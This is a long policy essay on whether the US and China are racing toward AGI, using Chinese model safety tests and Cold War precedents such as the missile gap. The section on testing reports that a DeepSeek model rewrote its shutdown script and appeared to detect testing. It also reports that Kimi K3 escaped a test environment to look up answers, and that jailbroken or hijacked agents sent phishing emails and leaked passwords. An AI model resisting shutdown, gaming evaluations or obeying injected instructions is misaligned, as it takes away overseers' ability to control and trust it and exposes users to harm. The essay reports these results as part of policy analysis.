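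These counts make Chinese practice look somewhat worse than it is. Many of the 857 releases were presumably minor variants, and models from 2021 posed little danger. The companies could also have run tests privately, and the approval process gives them a reason to do so, since they must send results to the CAC but to nobody else. But outsiders can't tell whether a company ran good private tests or none, and private tests for the CAC are mostly about content.

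### Testing the models from outside

The most-quoted outside test comes from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's refusals), compared with 8 percent for the US reference models. In a second test, testers hid malicious instructions in the material that agents were working on. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on US frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords in these simulations.

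The gap is too large to be an accident of wording, but the comparison isn't quite even. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran the model weights themselves instead of using the developers' own services. They could not have done this with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are secret, so filters run by the developers may have helped those two models. DeepSeek had drawn this distinction in its *Nature* paper two weeks earlier. In its own tests, R1 without filters was about as safe as a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and it was safer with DeepSeek's filters on. This is a fair defence of DeepSeek's app, but it does little to answer concerns about misuse of the weights, because a criminal who downloads them can leave the filters out.

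Tests by Holistic AI, a private firm, cast more doubt on any general verdict about Chinese models. When it tried to jailbreak seven models, MiniMax's M2 and Claude resisted every attempt, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. DeepSeek's model resisted 87 percent, Kimi K2 42 percent and one of Alibaba's Qwen models 32 percent. Holistic AI used different attacks and a different version of DeepSeek from CAISI, so its figures don't contradict CAISI's. Its results show that a Chinese company could match the best American safeguards if it chose to, and that several others either had not tried or had not succeeded.

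By 2026 DeepSeek was paying for an outside risk assessment. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails (the filters and instructions that surround a model in a commercial service) and compared it with the previous version, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

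Concordia AI found V4 Pro much safer than its predecessor and less dangerous than the leading models in all five areas. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. But jailbreaks that adapted to its defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 points. In tests of whether it would let itself be switched off, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them.

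The shutdown figures are hard to interpret because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was in a test. Concordia AI published the assessment in late November, more than three months after the date in the model's name and too late to inform anyone's decision at launch. Still, the company paid outsiders to publish results like these, which it would not have done if it cared only about speed.

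Other Concordia AI work suggests that the remaining problem is international. Its *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduced a platform that tracks 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The headline finding in May 2026 was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

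Moonshot has gone further than testing. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, saying it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

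| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points. Without them it would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The released model is still far better at hacking than K3, and somebody with enough computing power and suitable data could probably train the missing skill back in.

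The decision matters more for the race premise than for cybersecurity. Moonshot knowingly released a model that scored below DeepSeek's on this test, although it had built one that scored higher. We would not expect this if competition left no room for caution. Moonshot may also have had less noble reasons. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 had embarrassed the company by escaping a British test environment to look up the answers online. Restraint also cost Moonshot little revenue, since few paying customers want a model for breaking into computers and the company did not hold back the coding ability it sells.

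Z.ai's record is similarly mixed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risk. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) used the same model as its example of Chinese laboratories "forging ahead" with cyber skills while some American ones slowed their releases. Z.ai had improved those skills on purpose, and it advertised that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, which defenders could fix.

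### Measured against American rules

As of July 2026, an American developer needs no federal approval to release a chatbot to the public, though federal approval of new models has been proposed. President Biden's 2023 order made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years, but the measure did not become law. That September, California required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

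China regulates ordinary AI products much more than the US federal government does. An American company can launch a product first and deal with courts and state officials later, while a Chinese company has to satisfy the CAC before launch. The difference is smaller at the stage that matters most for AGI, because neither government generally requires a licence to train a frontier model or use it internally.

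Washington has at times been stricter than Beijing about dangerous capabilities. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, RANE reports. Eleven days later, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the Trump administration was still debating how best to release the two models. In the meantime Z.ai had let anyone download GLM-5.2, which RANE describes as almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. The American restriction was improvised and had as much to do with national security as with safety, but it held back two of the most capable models in the world. The CAC is not known to have held back any Chinese model for the same reasons.

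Neither government wanted a general slowdown. When American executives called for one in September, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). But Beijing would find it easier than Washington to change course. The CAC already has an office that tests models before launch and can refuse them, and it could add questions about bioweapons or self-replication to the ones about socialist values. If the CAC ever kept a leading Chinese model off the market because of its answers to the new questions, that would provide the evidence of Chinese restraint that is now missing.

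## Whether race claims resemble the missile gap

There is little direct evidence of what Beijing intends, so people also argue from precedent. Sceptics often cite the "missile gap", the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) makes this comparison and calls some warnings of an "AI gap" with China frothy. The precedent fits only some parts of the race premise well.

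### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. In a National Intelligence Estimate issued on 12 November, the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States expected to have 65 by 1961.

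In a chapter of the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of histories and declassified documents, the journalist Fred Kaplan explains where the number 500 came from. A year earlier, the agencies had predicted 500 long-range *bombers*. American attachés had counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air display in 1955, and Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. Its analysts worked out the factory's floor space from captured German photographs, calculated the most it could produce, and assumed that the Soviets would add a second factory. American targeting studies suggested that an attack on the United States would take about 500 bombers, so the result matched what the analysts thought Moscow needed.

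CIA economists then looked at the tail numbers in photographs of the planes. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed, so the forecast was about double what it should have been. Because of Sputnik, the agencies did not have to ask what else they had got wrong. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence kept the figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

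Five days before the November estimate, a committee of outside experts completed the Gaither Report for President Eisenhower. Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staffer, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that Eisenhower wanted a second opinion on early warning and protecting civilians. The committee also warned that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their bases. The report was secret, but a newspaper soon described it under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival".

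Doubts about the missile forecast began with the small number of Soviet ICBM tests, of which the CIA had detected only six by the summer of 1958. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the manufacturer of the American Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the true number was much higher. A committee from several agencies investigated and found no evidence for his claim. This puzzled Lanphier, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it. The CIA's count was inconsistent with the forecast, which turned out to be wrong.

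By February 1960 the agencies had concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. Their new estimate was still far too high, as the CIA's later comparison with the launchers the Soviets really had shows:

| | Actual launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

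Army and Navy intelligence dissented in the other direction, expecting about 50 missiles by mid-1961.

### Kennedy and the satellites

Democrats in Congress knew little about these disagreements. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who hoped to become president, relied on Air Force figures and on Lanphier, his former assistant. Eisenhower had better information. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and he had photographs from the U-2 spy plane, but he could not tell the Senate about the U-2 because it was secret.

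John F. Kennedy raised the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, saying on television in October that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common story that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he was president. But the briefings he received before then could not have settled the matter, because the official estimates were still too high. Thielmann criticizes Kennedy for preferring the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told him. Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two supplementary appropriations that raised the defence budget by more than 15 percent, according to the AbeBooks description of a book by Christopher Preble. Preble argues that the administration kept the myth alive to justify a military build-up.

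Satellite photographs and reports from a spy ended the belief in a missile gap. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. Further satellite photographs showed no missiles at many of the suspected sites. American officials wrote in 1961 that their June figure of 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high, and on 21 September the intelligence agencies cut it to between 10 and 25. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* reproduces the September estimate.

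Belfield and Ruhl quote the former presidential adviser Daniel Ellsberg as saying that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at "exactly four". Analysts arrived at that number later, with more evidence, and it does not appear in the declassified text of the estimate. Ellsberg is still right that the missile gap favoured the United States, which had about 40 operational ICBMs, roughly ten times the Soviet number.

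### Why the forecasts were so wrong

The basic mistake was to treat what the Soviets could build as what they would build. Thielmann adds that people then compared this Soviet maximum with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the new estimate described what the Soviets would probably do, rather than what they could do in theory. This was an improvement, but it looked like a trick to many senators, because a year earlier Gates's predecessor had said that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Lyndon Johnson, the future president, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed.

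The Soviets did not build as many ICBMs as they could because their first model, though powerful and reliable, was cumbersome, and crews could not keep it fuelled for long. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders chose to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, the Soviets were quickly building medium-range missiles, which worried Americans less than ICBMs did. The September 1961 estimate put the number of medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Europe.

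The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the real number mattered less than what Americans believed. The US Air Force had reason to believe him, because a large Soviet force justified a large American one and a bigger share of the budget for the Air Force. The intelligence staff of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, made the most extreme claims, briefing officials on missiles supposedly hidden in barns and medieval monasteries.

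Secrecy prevented some independent experts from noticing the problem. Analysts at RAND, which then worked for the Air Force, received estimates only through the Air Force and did not know that other agencies had lower ones. As a precaution, they also tested their conclusions against smaller Soviet forces, but even those had 150 or 250 missiles.

### What the AI debate has in common with it

Some race claims make the same inference from capacity to intent. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission based its case for an American AGI programme on China's technical progress and on advice to assume that China might spring a surprise. China has the engineers, the electricity and some of the chips for a serious AGI project, but to conclude that it is racing, one has to assume that its government will use them for the purpose Americans fear most. The Air Force likewise assumed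 that a Soviet factory would fill its floor space with bombers. Like the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe, China's spending on robots and industrial AI may be a large and real effort directed at something other than what Americans fear.

The monasteries have a counterpart too, in the habit of treating every sign of Chinese restraint as a possible deception.

AI companies have a stake in race claims and are as prominent now as the Air Force and Convair were in the missile gap debate. But the missile gap also shows the danger of dismissing a claim because of who makes it. Kaplan reports that few people at the CIA took the Army and Navy's low estimates seriously, partly because the two services wanted money that would otherwise have gone to Air Force missiles. Those estimates were the closest to the truth, though still more than ten times too high for mid-1961.

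Politicians still gain from warning that a rival is ahead, though the incentives have changed. Kennedy and Symington used the missile gap against Eisenhower, a president of the other party, who had private evidence against it and resisted. Today the race has support in both parties. Arbel and Tokson quote the Republican senator Ted Cruz on the need to "outrace" China and the Democrat Chuck Schumer's warning that a country that falls behind on AI "will fall behind everywhere". Amadori and colleagues cite an account that President Biden's senior officials privately explained their AI policy as a way to keep China from getting there first. Nobody in Washington now has both inside knowledge and a political reason to contradict the story, as Eisenhower did. A mistaken belief in a race could therefore last longer than belief in the missile gap did.

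### Where the comparison breaks down

No American analyst in 1958 had ever seen a Soviet ICBM, whereas anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it. Belfield and Ruhl relay a warning from the AI specialist Missy Cummings that a country could easily fake advances in AI and provoke its rivals into expensive imitation. This is much harder with a model whose weights are public. Government testers took a week to challenge the claim that Kimi K3 had caught up, while the missile gap claim lasted about four years. A bluff could still succeed with closed models, such as Alibaba's newest flagship, or with models a laboratory has not released.

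Chinese leaders also resemble Khrushchev less than the comparison suggests. State media did say that DeepSeek had put China in the lead, but Xi told the Politburo to face up to the gap with the most advanced countries. He may still intend to overtake them, but he isn't exaggerating China's strength to frighten the Americans, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles.

Believers in the missile gap said that the United States was about to fall behind, whereas most believers in an AI race say that it is ahead and that its lead is shrinking. Some sceptics agree that the lead is shrinking. Asia Society's analysis, which rejects the idea of a finish line, describes a fall from 12–14 months to two or three. News that America was ahead disproved the missile gap, but the same news about AI would not refute most race arguments. Anthropic, for example, already assumes an American lead and argues for export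 controls to extend it.

The possible error is also much smaller. The joint estimate of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, since there were only four. Careful measurements of the lag between American and Chinese models differ by months, and no reasonable correction would show that the capabilities of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu had been overestimated on that scale.

AI also differs from missiles in that companies can pursue it without a government decision. Only the Soviet state could deploy its ICBMs, so one decision by its leaders in about 1958 determined how many there would be. DeepSeek could pursue AGI even if Xi did not care about it, and American laboratories would still compete with each other. In a June 2026 working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson, who takes the race seriously, distinguishes a race among a handful of companies from one between two superpowers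 and calls both "barely controlled" (Ferguson 2026). Evidence that the Chinese government was not racing would rule out only the race between superpowers.

Finally, an ICBM is a weapon with one purpose, and its launchers are easy to define and count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of academic comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has so many uses, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. The same Chinese data centre might serve a bank and train a frontier model, so even a perfect count of data centres would reveal less about China's aims than a count of launchers revealed about the Soviet Union's.

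### The German bomb

Belfield and Ruhl's other example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Many of the scientists who called for it, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, feared that Nazi Germany would get a bomb first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a full-scale effort. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans kept racing after Germany had dropped out, and spent 0.4 percent of their national output on the project in 1944.

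This is closer to the AI case than the missile gap in one respect, because the question was whether a rival was trying to build a new technology, not how many copies of an existing one it had. It is also a harder example for sceptics to use, because it shows that a belief in a race can be false and still be reasonable to act on. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were "surely right" to start in 1942, given what they knew. Germany was at war with the United States, it had excellent physicists, and a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a disaster.

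How reasonable it is to act on weak evidence of a rival's project depends on how dangerous acting is. The scientists working on the atomic bomb in 1942 could act on weaker evidence than someone who sees a substantial chance that hurrying toward superintelligence will end in loss of human control, because they were not taking such a risk with their bomb. The world war also gave them a reason to expect a German bomb, and nobody has a comparable reason to expect a secret Chinese AGI project.

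The German case also shows that correcting a mistaken belief about a rival may change little. By late 1944, some people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, knew that Germany had no working programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost all of his colleagues stayed because by then they had other reasons to finish the work. American AI companies also have reasons besides China to keep building AI, including customers, investors and competition with one another.

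### When Americans underestimated their rivals

Americans have also underestimated their rivals, so these precedents don't justify discounting every warning about one. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and sooner than most American officials had expected. Kaplan writes that Keith Brewer, the head of naval intelligence, refused for years to believe it had happened. Brewer had worked at Oak Ridge, one of the Manhattan Project's main sites, and could not accept that another country could repeat what he and his colleagues had done. Some of the surprise at DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 (the "Sputnik moment") came from a similar underestimate of Chinese engineers.

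Missile forecasts went wrong in this direction too. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, a former RAND analyst, argued that American forecasts of Soviet missiles since the early 1960s had been too low, contrary to the popular belief that officials always exaggerate. Wohlstetter was not neutral. His 1959 article *The Delicate Balance of Terror* had relied on the same pessimistic estimates as the missile gap, even though he said that counting missiles was beside the point. But the CIA's own historians agree with him about the forecasts. *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* says that the agencies underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated them in the 1950s, though the error was smaller in percentage terms because the force was much larger by then. The analysts had not realised how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the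 United States.

The people who warned of a large Soviet missile force were wrong that it existed in 1961, but right that the Soviets would build one that decade. Penkovsky had called the gap a hoax, but said the Soviets would eventually have many missiles because their whole economy served that aim. The agencies took his account seriously. In September 1961 they still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBMs, but they forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. They had learned to judge what the Soviets wanted separately from how quickly the Soviets were building missiles.

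China's lack of a crash programme in 2026 does not rule one out later. The Soviets held back while they had a clumsy missile and sped up when they had a better one, and a Chinese government that is waiting for better domestic chips could do the same.

### What could play the part of the satellites

The missile gap is mainly a reason for caution about two claims in the race premise, that China shares the American laboratories' goal and that the Chinese state is backing its pursuit. People often argue for these claims, as they did for claims about Soviet missiles in 1958, by inferring what a rival is doing from what it could do. The analogy has little bearing on how close Chinese models are to American ones, since people can measure that. But the two uncertain claims matter a great deal. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the motive for an American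 superintelligence project depends on the assumption that adversaries are racing to build superintelligence too.

Analysts could use satellites to test the equivalent assumption about missiles because launch sites were large, had to be near railways and looked like the Soviet test range. The hard part, according to the CIA's historians, was proving a negative. One photograph could confirm a site, but only wide coverage could show that there weren't hundreds of others. Analysts also estimated, by comparison with the American programme, that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to half a million construction workers, and they found no trace of such an effort.

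Satellite photographs can show new power stations and very large data centres, but not which company is using the chips inside or what it is training. The nearest equivalent to Corona's coverage would be a reliable account of who uses China's best AI chips, since a crash programme would probably have to concentrate those chips in a few laboratories.

Some of the tools for such an account exist only as proposals. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests creating a specialised American body to track adversaries' progress and researching mechanisms built into AI chips that could verify compliance with an international agreement. Unlike Corona, which needed no permission from Moscow, chip mechanisms would need Beijing's consent, or at least Chinese companies that keep buying American chips. They would also provide no information about Huawei's chips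 unless China agreed to include them.

Even a complete record of the chips would leave the leadership's intentions uncertain, because a government can want AGI before it commits resources to it. Penkovsky supplied knowledge of Soviet intentions in 1961 from inside the defence ministry. Only a source of similar quality, or internal Chinese documents, could do the same now. As an easier improvement, American analysts could follow the approach Gates announced in 1960 and publish two forecasts, one of what China could do and one of what it will probably do.

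Better evidence would not persuade everyone. By September 1961 the satellites had covered only a little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The head of Air Force intelligence, who had the same evidence as the other agencies, insisted that the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

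## Whether acting on the premise creates the race

A mistaken belief about a rival can help make itself true. The American missile build-up of the early 1960s was partly a response to a Soviet force that did not yet exist, and it gave Moscow another reason to build that force. Nobody can say how much this mattered, because Penkovsky had reported that the Soviets planned to have many missiles anyway. Similarly, China might start racing on AI because the United States treats it as a competitor in a race, or it might do much the same whatever Washington did.

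### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the first possibility a security dilemma. One state takes steps to make itself safer. Its rival can't be sure the steps are defensive, so it responds in kind, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. John Herz coined the term in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis explained that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

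AI does badly on the second count, because outsiders can't tell what a data centre is for and its owner's assurances prove little. American officials describe export controls as protection, but in Beijing they can look like a plan to keep China weak permanently. It is still unclear whether AI favours attackers. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear it could help states find an enemy's submarines or build a missile defence that lets nothing through, as well as the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes.

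Chinese scholars also recognise this problem. In May 2026 Cai Cuihong of Fudan University described a paradox in which the harder each side seeks security through a technological lead, the more insecurity both may create. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises Cai's argument and proposed solution, which is for the two countries to adopt shared guardrails.

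It may take little suspicion to start a race. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative payoffs, adjusted for the danger of losing control, a country that races gets 2 whatever the other does. A country that holds back gets 3 if the other also holds back and 0 if the other races. If it thinks the other will race with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 2 once *p* is greater than one third.

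Suppose that each country sees a 20 percent chance that the other is racing, so both hold back. The United States then builds a huge computing cluster in case China is racing, and China's estimate rises to 40 percent. That is above the one-third threshold, so China's best choice is now to race. The United States sees China racing and concludes that it was right to build the cluster. The threshold comes from invented numbers, but with other numbers too, a country can have reason to race while believing that its rival probably isn't racing.

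All of this assumes that both countries would rather hold back if they could trust each other. If China were determined to build superintelligence first whatever the United States did, there would be no dilemma, because American restraint would help China.

### Three dangers of provoking China

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in an October 2026 paper that the United States is in danger of starting such a spiral. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the race story takes hold. They point out that the two countries have not imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it let Nvidia sell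 H200 chips to China.

The point about the H200 is weaker than it looks, because Trump's advisers defended chip sales as a way to win a contest for market share. The sales show disagreement about what the United States should try to win as much as a lack of interest in winning. The other evidence fits what Chinese plans and spending suggest.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in provoking China. The simplest is *being overtaken*. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. This danger is greatest if they are right that China is not racing, because the United States would then be provoking its strongest competitor into joining the race. China's shortage of computing power makes a Chinese victory unlikely for now, though the government might reduce the shortage if it committed fully to the effort.

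*War* could come about in several ways. Military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, and a state that feared a sudden attack might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. And a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack before that happened.

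Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that last scenario. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extraordinarily reckless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think the temptation to attack would be strongest if a rival's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also think a race would raise the risk that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, ends in war.

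*Loss of control* is the danger they consider new. Besides the pressure to cut corners, they mention the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious of several actors to decide what happens to all of them. If five laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Provoking China into a race would add laboratories and make each one more hurried.

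Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, however, will neither start a war to prevent it nor be provoked into a race for it. Chinese leaders have to believe that somebody might build it before they can react as Rendall and colleagues fear. American models may do more to persuade them than American speeches about winning. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's most respected foreign policy think tanks, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. American companies would have built models like Mythos even if they were racing only against each other, so a president who stopped talking about a race would remove only part of the provocation.

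The claim that China could be provoked is also a prediction, and Rendall and colleagues don't give an example of an American move that made China pursue AGI harder. China's responses to American policy since 2015 are the obvious place to look for one.

### What China did after American moves

China's drive to make its own chips is much older than the US controls on AI chips. The Chinese government set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014. In May 2015 it issued Made in China 2025, an industrial plan under which Chinese factories were to supply 40 percent of their own core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. The United States did not broadly restrict AI chips until October 2022.

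The fund's size gives a rough idea of what American pressure added. It started with about 139 billion yuan in 2014, then raised 204 billion in a second round in 2019 and 344 billion in a third in 2024. Between the first two rounds, the United States temporarily cut off the telecoms company ZTE and blacklisted Huawei. Between the second and third, it restricted AI chips. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. This looks more like an existing programme accelerating than a new one starting.

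The controls probably changed more for Chinese AI developers. Whatever the plan called for, they had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips while they could get Nvidia's best. The controls cut off that access, which gave Huawei a market.

The chain of reactions did not begin in Washington, either. In 2018, American trade officials cited Made in China 2025 to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. Beijing saw the plan as a way to depend less on foreigners, while Washington saw it as an attack on American industry. The two countries were therefore in a security dilemma well before the arguments about AGI.

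China's reluctance to let its companies buy the Nvidia chips that the United States permits is a clearer example of a response to American actions. In July 2025, after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found this insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. China's internet regulator also questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking devices for exported chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many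 years behind.

In this case, Beijing reacted against an American concession. Refusing to sell chips had looked like an attempt to hold China back, and selling them now looked like an attempt to make it dependent. The dilemma is harder to escape if both strict and loose controls can look hostile. But Beijing's response also slowed Chinese developers in the short run, whereas the prediction of a provoked race requires them to speed up.

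China's travel advice is the closest thing to the secrecy of an arms race. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might have them detained as bargaining chips. The second fear had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Huawei's finance chief at the request of the United States. But the advice came within weeks of DeepSeek's success, so officials may just have realized that Chinese researchers now knew things worth protecting.

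Beijing also became more protective of companies. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) reports that Beijing blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI agent tool with Chinese founders, while the White House was accusing Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale". Both governments were guarding their technology from each other, but neither measure shows that China wanted AGI sooner.

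Beijing announced no new target or large new budget for frontier models in response to the American AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which spoke of dominance. Either would have been better evidence of a provoked race than the steps China did take. Three days after the plan, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, and China published its own action plan for global governance. Beijing surely welcomed the contrast with Washington, but China holds the conference every year, and Xi had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The AI Plus guidance that followed in August also predated the American plan in origin, since Li had announced AI Plus in March 2024.

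| Chinese conduct | Older than the American move? | What the American move probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Building a domestic chip industry | Yes, from 2014 and 2015 | Urgency, and customers for Huawei |
| Discouraging purchases of permitted Nvidia chips | No, though the wish for independence was | Most of the cause |
| Advising researchers not to visit the United States | No | Fear of detention, alongside new secrets to protect |
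| Proposing global AI governance | Yes, from 2023 | A chance to look more cooperative than Washington |

American policy seems to have made China more self-reliant and more guarded, but not to have made it hurry towards superintelligence. Self-reliance could still lead to a race later, once Chinese factories can supply a crash programme, and American controls would have helped to create that industry. The more plausible worry is therefore that American pressure is building China's ability to race before China has decided to.

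The reaction is easier to document on the American side, where Trump openly gave competition with China as a reason not to slow AI development, regardless of what China was doing.

### Beijing in May

The two governments had formally discussed AI risks once before, in May 2024. Later that year they agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and then the talks lapsed for two years.

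Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 revived them, but the first official accounts of the visit do not mention AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans and beef. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang said that the two countries should keep competition within proper limits and not turn it into a zero-sum game.

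China confirmed an agreement on AI four days after the visit, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue and that the two "leading AI powers" should work together to develop and govern the technology. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Bessent was more specific and promised a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

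Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called the AI race narrative deeply problematic because it increases mistrust and rewards the wrong things. Xiao also warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and suggested a channel for reporting incidents. Xiao is an academic and doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but China and the United States adopted the suggestion four months later.

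### Washington in September

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade the weekend before Xi's state visit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. The Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The leaders approved it during the visit of 23 to 25 September.

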